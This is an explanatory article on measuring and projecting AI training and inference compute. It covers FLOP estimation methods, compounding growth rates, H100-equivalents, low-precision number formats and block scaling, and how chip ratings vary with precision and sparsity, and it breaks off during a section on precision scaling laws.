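# Projecting AI Training and Inference Compute Ten Years Ahead: exaFLOPS, Hardware Efficiency and Low-Precision Arithmetic

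## What is counted, and how growth compounds over ten years

In AI, "compute" means the arithmetic that chips do to build and run models. Training a model means using a very large body of text or other data to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions, write code or make images. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers that chips store in floating-point form (a fraction with an exponent), so researchers measure compute by counting floating-point operations.

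Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Manufacturers now rate their larger systems in exaFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. A projection to the mid-2030s compounds such growth over ten years, so a small misunderstanding about what the starting figure counts can become a very large error by the end.

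### Amounts and speeds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because product names write the speed as FLOPS, while many research papers write the amount as FLOPs. Multiplying speed by time gives the amount, so a machine that sustains one petaFLOP/s for a day performs 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Some researchers use this amount, the petaFLOP/s-day, as their unit for training runs, as in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026).

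The training runs in the table below come from a list by Epoch AI.

| Prefix | Value | A training run of that order (FLOP) | Hardware of that order (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| peta | 10¹⁵ | iCCCP, an MIT vision model of 2010: 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | One NVIDIA H100 chip: 0.99 × 10¹⁵ (16-bit, dense) |
| exa | 10¹⁸ | The original Transformer, 2017: 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | A cluster of 1,024 H100s: 1.01 × 10¹⁸ (16-bit, dense) |
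| zetta | 10²¹ | OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019: 1.9 × 10²¹ | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis: about 3 × 10²¹ (8-bit, dense) |
| yotta | 10²⁴ | Google's PaLM, 2022: 2.5 × 10²⁴ | None |

Each speed in the table has two labels, its precision and whether it is dense or sparse. Precision is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies, and chips can usually perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. A dense rating counts only the operations the chip performs, while a sparse rating also counts those it skips because some values are zero.

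At its rated speed, a single H100 would finish iCCCP's training in about a second and PaLM's in about 80 years. Training runs have since become much larger than PaLM's. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 yottaFLOP. Twice that would be about 10²⁷ FLOP, or one ronnaFLOP.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

Few developers publish the compute behind a model, so outsiders estimate it. One method starts from the model itself. A language model reads text as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. In the forward pass, the computation that turns a token into a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters thus spends about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much, or 4N. The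 sum is 6N per token, and over D training tokens:

**training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compares this rule with a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the fuller calculation's 4.06 × 10²⁵. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The compute needed for attention depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same rule and estimates that the omitted attention is about 2% of the total.

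The 6N rule greatly undercounts operations on very long texts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models from Switzerland, gives both tokens per second and operations per second for each phase of training a 70-billion-parameter model. In the first phase each chip handled 713 tokens a second, which the 6N rule converts to 299 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second, here in 16-bit training), while the report gives 325. In the last phase, which extended the model to texts of about 262,000 tokens, each chip handled 119 tokens a second, which the rule converts to 50 teraFLOP/s, while the report gives 166. This phase covered only about 2% of the tokens, which limits its effect on the total.

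For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters, because each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token, so *UberWeb* (2026) puts the compute for training it on 17 trillion tokens at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

The other method starts from the machines:

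**training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the work achieves. The European Commission (2025) sets out both methods in its guidelines for companies that must check their models against the EU AI Act's compute thresholds. It accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%.

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, discloses enough to try both methods on one run. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and its main training phase used 5.5 trillion tokens. The first method gives

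6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For the second, the team used 512 H100s for about 9.5 days and then 1,024 for 35 days, which makes 40,704 chip-days or 3.52 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 teraFLOP/s for dense 16-bit arithmetic, and the team reports 41% utilisation. That gives

(3.52 × 10⁹) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.41 ≈ 1.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is 35% more. Most of the gap is downtime. The 44.5 days include crashes and restarts, while the 41% describes the chips when they were working. At the reported pace of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, 5.5 trillion tokens need only about 32,500 chip-days, four fifths of the time that elapsed. With that figure the hardware method yields 1.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 8% of the other, and attention probably explains much of the remainder. Over the whole 44.5 days, stoppages included, the useful share of rated speed was nearer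 30% than 41%.

Erben and colleagues report that counting operations from the model and estimating them from hardware use usually give similar results, differing by a factor of two at most, even when the estimator has to guess some of the inputs. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, favours counting operations from the model where possible, because the hardware method often requires a guess at utilisation, typically 30–50% in large training runs. Compute for the most advanced commercial models is much harder to estimate, since their makers seldom disclose parameters, tokens or chip-hours. Epoch AI labels its weakest estimates, such as the one for GPT-4, "speculative", meaning that the 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in either direction.

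Neither the Commission nor Epoch AI adjusts the count for precision. An 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one, although a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit multiplications per second. Some of the growth in training FLOP may therefore reflect a move to lower-precision operations rather than more or better chips.

### The cost of running a model

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model uses about 64 billion FLOP per token. Trinity Large uses only 26 billion, despite having more than twelve times as many parameters in total.

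Inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, because each training token takes about three times as much arithmetic. For the Olmo 3 run above, that is about 16.5 trillion tokens. Attention adds more arithmetic in long conversations, as it does in training. The 2N rule counts only arithmetic, but a chip generating text one token at a time may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory.

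### The H100-equivalent

Data centres contain many kinds of chips, so adding up their computing power requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, floating-point or integer, by the same figure for an H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. It says the choice rarely changes the comparison between chips, because rated speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves.

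An H100 performs about 2 petaFLOP/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest data centre it knows of, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 3 zettaFLOP/s. The same site would provide roughly 1.5 zettaFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic and 6 in sparse 8-bit arithmetic, so a figure in exaFLOPS or zettaFLOPS is hard to interpret unless it specifies the precision and whether the arithmetic is dense or sparse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips delivered up to its release at more than 15 million H100e, or about 30 zettaFLOP/s at 8 bits, and the total has grown since. Reaching one yottaFLOP/s at 8 bits would take about 500 million H100e.

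H100e measures compute at 8-bit precision, so a high 4-bit rating does not raise a new chip's H100e figure. The unit also leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a November 2026 analysis by Jason Li in which the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e alone would have understated that growth in capacity by a large amount.

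### What ten years does to a growth rate

If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of g¹⁰ in ten years. The same rate can be given as a doubling time of 12 × log 2 ÷ log g months, or as log₁₀ g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Orders of magnitude are the easiest to use for long projections because they add. Growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year comes to 7 in a decade, which is a factor of ten million.

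Applied to three rates from Epoch AI's dashboard, the arithmetic gives:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 9.8 million |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | 9,500 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 54 |

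The first multiple in the table is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the annual growth rate behind it. Over ten years, 4× a year compounds to about 1 million and 6× to about 60 million, so an uncertainty of 20% either way in the annual rate becomes a 58-fold range in the result. The result also depends on the period and models chosen. For a broader set of models since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4× a year, which compounds to 2.7 million, just over a quarter of the figure in the table. All of these calculations assume a constant rate. The interval reflects uncertainty about the past trend, but not about whether that trend will continue.

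The first two rows also conflict with each other. The annual growth factor for training compute is twice that for the computing power of newly sold chips. If both rates held for ten years, and the length and efficiency of training runs stayed the same, the share of new chips that a run needs would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A run that started with a thousandth of the new chips would end up needing slightly more than all of them. Well before then, either training compute would have to grow more slowly or chip sales would have to grow faster.

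### The factors behind useful compute

A growth rate for training compute mixes several causes, and they do not have the same prospects. An identity separates them:

**total useful compute = money × price-performance at fixed precision × gain from shorter formats × utilisation × time**

Multiplying spending on chips by price-performance, the rated FLOP/s per dollar at one chosen precision, gives the chips' rated speed at that precision. The gain from shorter formats is the factor by which rated speed increases when moving to fewer bits. Multiplying rated speed by utilisation gives achieved speed, and multiplying that by running time gives the total compute in FLOP.

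Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data gives a central estimate of about $25,600 for the average price of an H100 in 2025. At that price, $1 million buys 39 chips, rated together at about 39 petaFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Doing all the work in 8-bit arithmetic could double that to nearly 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the compute used in the main training phase of Olmo 3, if utilisation and model quality did not fall. The price covers only the chips, not servers, networks, buildings or electricity. The calculation is slightly different for rented chips, because an hourly price already includes the time.

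Epoch AI broke down past growth in training compute in a similar way, and the product of its component trends matched the trend it measured directly. It also considered utilisation as a separate component and found a slight upward trend, but only 22 models had usable figures.

The factors multiply, so a forecaster can project each one separately, but some have ceilings. Utilisation that starts at 40% can rise at most 2.5-fold, and number formats can lose only so many bits. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of leading training runs at two to four months and cite the view that runs are unlikely ever to exceed a year, so runs could become perhaps three to six times longer. Price-performance can keep compounding, but at 1.49× a year it contributes only a factor of 54 towards the 9.8 million in the table. The other four factors would have to multiply to about 180,000, and of these, only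 money has no ceiling in the arithmetic.

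## How shorter number formats raise a chip's rated speed

Rubin, NVIDIA's newest data-centre chip, multiplies 4-bit numbers almost nine times as fast as 16-bit ones. Part of that gain arises because shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply, and part depends on how designers divide up the silicon. Advertised figures often include a further gain that comes only from how manufacturers count operations.

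### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold an exponent (a power of two), and the rest hold the mantissa, the digits that follow a leading 1. The number 10, for example, is 1.25 × 2³, so its exponent is 3 and its mantissa holds the 0.25. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the mantissa bits determine how many steps the format has between one power of two and the next. Seven mantissa bits give 128 steps, and one gives two.

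| Format | Bits used | Sign, exponent, mantissa | Largest value | Worst rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000006% |
| TF32 | 19 | 1, 8, 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.4% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 6% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 11% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 20% |

The last column excludes numbers very close to zero, where errors are larger. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off, so it covers the same range in coarser steps. TF32, an NVIDIA format, keeps three more mantissa bits than BF16. The shorter formats are named after their bit counts, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. E5M2 has one more exponent bit and one fewer mantissa bit. Its wider range suits gradients (the corrections that training applies to a model's parameters), which vary greatly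 in size.

The four-bit format E2M1 has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so it can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign.

### Why more short multipliers fit on a chip

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas by long multiplication, multiplying every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other. A BF16 mantissa has eight bits including the leading 1, so the circuit must form and add 64 one-bit products. FP32 needs 576, E4M3 needs 16 and E2M1 needs four. The area and energy of this part of the circuit are therefore roughly proportional to the square of the mantissa's length.

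The rest of the circuit shrinks more slowly. It still has to add exponents, line up the products and sum them, usually at 32-bit precision. A given set of wires to the multipliers also carries only twice as many numbers when each number is half as long. In practice, halving the bits has often doubled the speed. At the Hot Chips conference, Tirumala and Wong (2024) gave the dense rate for each processing block in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips as 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle in 16-bit arithmetic, 8,192 in 8-bit and 16,384 in 4-bit.

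A chip's rated speed is its number of processing blocks multiplied by the operations each block performs per cycle and by the clock speed. AMD lists 256 processing blocks and a peak clock of 2.4 GHz for its MI455X chip. If each block performs 65,536 operations per cycle, the product is 40.3 petaFLOP/s, which matches AMD's advertised 4-bit dense rating. This calculation assumes that every multiplier is busy in every cycle and isn't based on any measured workload.

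### Block scaling, worked by hand

A format that covers only 0.5 to 6 is of little use by itself, because the numbers inside a model span a far wider range. Block scaling gives each small group of numbers a shared multiplier, called a scale. To store the group, the system divides each number by the scale and rounds to the nearest E2M1 value. Multiplying the stored value by the scale recovers an approximation of the original number.

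MXFP4, an open industry format, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale as an E4M3 number, which can fall between powers of two. An NVFP4 block takes 16 × 4 bits plus 8 for the scale, or 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4. Moving from FP8 to NVFP4 therefore reduces memory use by a factor of about 1.8, slightly less than the factor of 2 implied by the names. Because E4M3 has a narrower range than MXFP4's scales, NVFP4 also applies one 32-bit scale to the whole array of numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, gives the full procedure. The example below sets the 32-bit scale to 1.

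Suppose the largest magnitude in a block is 3.30. The ideal scale is 3.30 ÷ 6 = 0.55, which would turn 3.30 into 6, the largest E2M1 value. The nearest E4M3 value to 0.55 is 0.5625. For MXFP4, a scale of 0.5 would turn 3.30 into 6.6, which is out of range, so NVIDIA's method rounds up to the next power of two, 1. Eight of the block's 16 numbers then come out as follows.

| Original | Divided by 0.5625 | Stored E2M1 value | Recovered from NVFP4 | NVFP4 error | Recovered from MXFP4 |
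|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| −0.30 | −0.53 | −0.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.5 |
| 0.80 | 1.42 | 1.5 | 0.84 | +0.04 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 1.87 | 2 | 1.13 | +0.08 | 1 |
| −1.45 | −2.58 | −3 | −1.69 | −0.24 | −1.5 |
| 1.80 | 3.20 | 3 | 1.69 | −0.11 | 2 |
| −2.60 | −4.62 | −4 | −2.25 | +0.35 | −3 |
| 3.30 | 5.87 | 6 | 3.38 | +0.08 | 3 |

The average size of the error is 0.13 for NVFP4 and 0.19 for MXFP4. The MXFP4 scale leaves the two largest E2M1 values, 4 and 6, unused. But a largest value just above 3 is close to the worst case for MXFP4. If the largest value were exactly 6, both formats would use a scale of 1 and store identical numbers.

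One very large number can make the other numbers in its block less accurate. If the 3.30 in the table were 33, the NVFP4 scale would rise to 5.5 and the smallest non-zero magnitude in the block would be 2.75. Four of the other seven numbers would then round to zero. Smaller blocks limit this error to fewer numbers but require storing more scales.

The scales add little arithmetic. The chip multiplies the 4-bit values from two blocks, sums the 16 products, then multiplies the sum by the two scales. Rounding errors partly cancel in long sums, but only experiments can show whether a model trains well despite these errors.

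### One chip and five ratings

NVIDIA publishes the following ratings for Rubin, a GPU like the H100, and for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs.

| Format | One Rubin GPU (petaFLOP/s) | 100 MW site (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| TF32, dense | 2 | 80 |
| BF16, dense | 4 | 160 |
| FP8 or FP6, dense | 17.5 | 700 |
| NVFP4 "training", dense | 35 | 1,400 |
| NVFP4 "inference", sparse | 50 | 2,000 |

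The same chip's rated speed is 12.5 times higher in the last row than in the BF16 row. A single site can therefore be rated at 160 exaFLOPS in dense 16-bit arithmetic or 2 zettaFLOPS in sparse 4-bit arithmetic, with the same chips, buildings and power supply. Reaching one yottaFLOPS would take 6,250 such sites at the first rating and 500 at the second. If a forecaster takes a starting point from one of these rows and a target from the other, the 12.5-fold error equals nearly three years of growth at 2.5× a year, the recent rate for the computing power of newly sold AI chips.

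In H100-equivalents, which always use dense 8-bit ratings, one Rubin counts as 8.8 and the site as about 350,000.

The number of chips in the site is also an assumption. NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 is for sites that use its DSX data-centre platform. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA expects better power management to fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power supply. A site without that improvement would hold fewer chips and have a lower rating in every format.

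### Halving the bits does not reliably double the rating

On the H100, going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the dense rating. On the original Blackwell chip, the B200, the rating doubles from 16 to 8 bits and again from 8 to 4. Later chips' ratings don't double at every step. The rating of Blackwell Ultra (which NVIDIA sells as the B300 and in a rack called the GB300) doubles from 16 to 8 bits but triples from 8 to 4. From 16 to 8 bits, Rubin's rating rises 4.4-fold and that of AMD's MI455X rises fourfold. Both then double from 8 to 4.

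These differences come from decisions about how to use a chip's area. Both Blackwell versions have 208 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA, yet Blackwell Ultra has a 50% higher dense 4-bit rating. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that NVIDIA removed many of the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs and AI does not, and used the space for 4-bit and 6-bit units. As a result, NVIDIA's 64-bit rating for its eight-chip HGX systems fell from 296 teraFLOP/s with B200s to 10 with B300s.

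The HGX system's rating for 8-bit integers (INT8) also fell, from 72 to 3 quadrillion operations per second, both sparse. Rubin performs 0.25 quadrillion dense INT8 operations per second and 17.5 quadrillion dense FP8 operations, 70 times as many, although both formats are 8 bits long. Both Rubin and the MI455X process 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, so a shorter format doesn't always raise speed.

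AMD also favoured the formats that AI developers want. In its white paper on the MI455X's design, AMD says that peak operations per cycle rose up to fourfold from the previous chip for MXFP4 and MXFP8, but only up to twofold for other formats.

A forecast that assumes speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved would have missed most of Rubin's 8-bit gain. Projecting that gain forward would be equally risky, because designers have a limited amount of silicon to move from long formats to short ones, and a 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

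### Sparse ratings

Structured sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. In NVIDIA's 2:4 version, at least two of every four neighbouring values must be zero. The chip stores the other two and their positions, so it does two multiplications instead of four and can finish in half the time. The sparse rating still counts all four multiplications. The H100's 16-bit rating of 1,979 teraFLOP/s is a sparse rating, and the dense rating is half as high, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet.

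Trained models rarely have zeros in this pattern, so developers normally have to set half the values to zero and then repair any loss of accuracy. Patel and colleagues describe 2:4 sparsity as something "which no one uses". Rubin may change that. ServeTheHome reports that Rubin's "adaptive sparsity" skips values that are merely near zero, that developers can switch it on for inference with a single setting, and that most models need no changes, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA also showed sparse results close to dense ones on several benchmarks. This makes Rubin's sparse rating more relevant to inference than those of earlier chips, but the evidence so far comes from NVIDIA.

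Halving a chip's sparse rating, the usual advice for estimating its dense rating, can give the wrong answer for recent chips. The B200's sparse 4-bit rating is twice its dense one, but the ratio is 1.33 for the B300 and 1.43 for Rubin. Halving Rubin's sparse rating of 50 petaFLOP/s gives 25, but its dense rating is 35. Sparse ratings can also hide improvements in dense performance. In HGX systems, NVIDIA rates both the B200 and the B300 at 18 petaFLOP/s in sparse 4-bit arithmetic, although the dense rating rose from 9 to 13.5.

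Manufacturers sometimes compare a sparse figure with a dense one. At Rubin's launch, NVIDIA described the chip's 4-bit inference speed as five times Blackwell's (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*). That claim divides Rubin's sparse 50 petaFLOP/s by Blackwell's dense 10, whereas comparing dense figures for both chips gives a ratio of 3.5. Specialists can also confuse the two kinds of figure. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues described the 50 petaFLOP/s planned for Rubin as dense, but NVIDIA now labels it sparse.

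### Packages, links and missing labels

What counts as one chip is also a convention. The H100 has one large die, or piece of silicon, while Blackwell and Rubin each join two in a single package. In 2025 NVIDIA planned to count each die as a GPU from Rubin onwards, which would have made its 72-package rack the "NVL144". By January 2026 it was using "NVL72" again, according to Lockwood's online notes on the chip. The rack is rated at 3.6 exaFLOP/s (4-bit, sparse) under either name, which is 25 petaFLOP/s per GPU when divided by 144 and 50 when divided by 72. Even with a consistent count, growth per package comes partly from added silicon. A Blackwell package has 2.6 times as many transistors as an H100.

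NVIDIA and AMD usually quote the bandwidth of links between chips as the sum of both directions. The 1.8 terabytes per second that NVIDIA quotes for each Blackwell GPU is 0.9 out and 0.9 in. AMD quotes 3.6 terabytes per second for the MI455X, which has 36 links that each carry 400 gigabits per second each way, or 1.8 terabytes per second in one direction across all the links. Patel and colleagues point out that networking companies normally quote one direction only, so a comparison between the two industries can be wrong by a factor of two, or of 16 if it also confuses bits with bytes.

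Some rated speeds are for emulated arithmetic. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 130 teraFLOP/s for ordinary FP32 arithmetic and 400 teraFLOP/s for FP32 matrix multiplication. The higher figure comes from algorithms that emulate 32-bit arithmetic on the chip's low-precision matrix units.

Other figures don't state the precision at all. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, for example, gives 42.5 exaFLOPS for a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips. That is 4.6 petaFLOP/s per chip, or 2.3 times the H100's dense 8-bit rating. Epoch AI uses the same ratio for this chip, so the pod's figure must be for dense 8-bit arithmetic. According to the same Google page, a pod of the company's next training chip, the TPU 8t, has nearly three times the compute. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* puts the new pod at 121 exaFLOP/s, which is a 4-bit figure and presumably a dense one.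 Google Cloud says elsewhere that 4-bit support doubles the speed of the chip's matrix units, so the new pod would run at about 60 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, 1.4 times the speed of the old one. The rest of the nearly threefold gain comes from the shorter format.

### Putting two figures on the same basis

A fair comparison of two advertised speeds takes four steps:

1. Identify the number format behind each figure, and choose a length that both chips support.
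2. Use the manufacturer's dense rating. Halve a sparse rating only if the manufacturer states that the dense one is half.
3. Divide the rating of a rack or site by the number of packages, and note how many dies each package contains.
4. Check the result against another published figure, such as the ratio between two formats.

The last step catches mistakes in the specifications. NVIDIA rates a 72-GPU Blackwell Ultra system at 720 petaFLOP/s in FP8 "without sparsity", which would mean 10 dense petaFLOP/s per GPU. But NVIDIA's comparison of its chips lists Blackwell Ultra at 5 dense and 10 sparse petaFLOP/s in FP8. NVIDIA also states that the chip's 15 petaFLOP/s in dense NVFP4 is three times its FP8 speed, which matches the dense figure of 5. The 720 petaFLOP/s rating must therefore assume sparsity.

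The table shows the procedure applied to five chips, with all ratings in petaFLOP/s per package. The B200 and B300 figures are for HGX systems. The same chips are rated about 11% higher in NVIDIA's rack systems.

| Chip | Highest advertised rating | 16-bit, dense | 8-bit, dense | 4-bit, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 3.96 (8-bit, sparse) | 0.99 | 1.98 | Not supported |
| NVIDIA B200 | 18 (4-bit, sparse) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
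| NVIDIA B300 | 18 (4-bit, sparse) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 50 (4-bit, sparse) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |
| AMD MI455X | 40.3 (4-bit, dense) | 5.0 | 20.1 | 40.3 |

Rubin is about four times as fast as an H100 in dense 16-bit arithmetic and 8.8 times as fast in dense 8-bit. Dividing Rubin's highest rating by the H100's dense 16-bit rating gives 51, but that ratio mixes number formats. NVIDIA also mixes formats when it states that Blackwell Ultra offers 7.5 times the performance of the H100, because it compares dense 4-bit arithmetic on the new chip with dense 8-bit on the old. With 8-bit arithmetic on both chips, the ratio in rack systems is 2.5.

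Rubin's highest rating, which is sparse, is 24% above the MI455X's, which is dense. AMD gives no sparse rating for 4-bit arithmetic, and ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* confirms that the chip's 40 petaFLOP/s rating is dense. On dense ratings, the MI455X is about 15% faster than Rubin at both 4 and 8 bits, and 25% faster at 16. For their racks of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA advertises 3.6 exaFLOP/s (4-bit, sparse) and AMD 2.9 (4-bit, dense), but NVIDIA's dense 4-bit figure is 2.5.

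## Whether 4-bit arithmetic can replace 16-bit arithmetic

A chip's high 4-bit rating is useful only if models still work well at such low precision. In 2026 NVIDIA trained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. Its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 0.4% above that of short 16-bit comparison runs. But NVIDIA kept some layers in higher-precision formats so that training would stay stable, and those layers keep the speedup well below the ratio of a chip's 4-bit rating to its 16-bit rating.

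### Why training needs more precision than inference

Quantising a model means rounding its numbers to a shorter format. During inference, each layer multiplies its inputs, called activations, by its weights. Training adds two more multiplications per layer, one to calculate how the model's error depends on the activations and one to calculate how it depends on the weights. A rounding error during inference affects one answer, but a rounding error during training can change the weights and carry over into every later step.

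Many gradients are tiny compared with the largest one in their block, and the 4-bit format E2M1 has no value between 0 and 0.5. If a weight receives 1,000 gradients in a row that each come to 0.2 after scaling, rounding to the nearest value turns them all into 0, and the weight misses a total change of 200. This error accumulates because it always has the same sign, whereas random errors would mostly cancel over so many steps. Outliers, numbers far larger than the rest of their block, make the problem worse by causing more of the others to round to zero.

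Running totals need more than 16 bits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 values are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.001 to 1 rounds back to 1. NVIDIA's method in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* therefore keeps the main copy of the weights, the accumulated gradients and the optimiser's state in 32 bits. It reduces only the inputs to the large matrix multiplications to 4 bits.

Rounding harms inference less than training, but the harm depends on how long the model trained. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained small models in 16 bits and then rounded their weights. The damage grew with the number of training tokens per parameter. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, it became noticeable at about 5 bits and dominated below that. Developers often train small models for a very long time to reduce the cost of inference,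 but this also makes rounding more damaging.

Quantisation-aware training reduces the damage that rounding does to a model. The developer rounds the weights in the forward pass, so that the model learns to work with rounded values, but keeps a higher-precision copy of them and runs the backward pass in high precision. DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model, uses this approach to get FP4 weights for its experts, the sub-networks among which a mixture-of-experts model divides its tokens. These shorter weights take up less memory and move to the arithmetic units faster. However, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *1-Bit Wonder* that quantisation-aware training typically needs more compute and memory than ordinary training. DeepSeek-V4 is therefore evidence that 4-bit weights work in a finished model, but it doesn't show whether a model can be trained with 4-bit arithmetic.

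### How developers keep 4-bit training stable

Stochastic rounding removes the bias by rounding up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. A gradient of 0.2 lies two fifths of the way from 0 to 0.5, so it has a 40% chance of becoming 0.5 and a 60% chance of becoming 0. Over 1,000 steps the rounded gradients add up to about 200, give or take 8. However, the typical error in each number is larger. When NVIDIA tried stochastic rounding on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training converged if it was applied only to the gradients, but diverged (the loss rose instead of falling) if it was applied to the weights or activations.

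A random Hadamard transform reduces outliers by spreading each one over a group of numbers. It flips the signs of some numbers at random, adds and subtracts the numbers in fixed patterns, and scales down the results. For example, the group (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). In a group of 16, a lone outlier shrinks to a quarter of its size. Transforming both matrices in a multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged, because (AH)(HᵀB) = AB, where A and B are the matrices and H is the transform. NVIDIA uses the transform only in the multiplication that produces the weight gradients, because applying it to the other two multiplications raised the loss of the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

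With block scaling, the same weight can also round to different values in the forward and backward passes. The backward pass transposes the weight matrix, so each block of 16 contains different weights and can have a different scale. The gradients are then those of a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass. NVIDIA avoids this by giving each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale.

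Even with these techniques, some layers need more than 4 bits. The last layers are the most sensitive to low precision, and NVIDIA recommends keeping about 15% of the network, mostly at the end, in BF16 or an 8-bit format. In its 12-billion-parameter test model, NVIDIA kept 10 of 62 blocks in BF16, although further tests suggested the final four would have been enough. It also kept the attention scores, embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) and output layer in 16 or 32 bits.

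### Three scaling laws and three optimal precisions

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from a model's size and training data. Kumar and colleagues added precision to such a law. They trained 465 models of 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, at precisions from 3 to 16 bits, and found that rounding raises the loss in much the same way as removing parameters:

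**loss = a ÷ Nₑᵅ + b ÷ Dᵝ + c**

**Nₑ = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ₁)) × (1 − e^(−P/γ₂)) × (1 − e^(−P/γ₃))**

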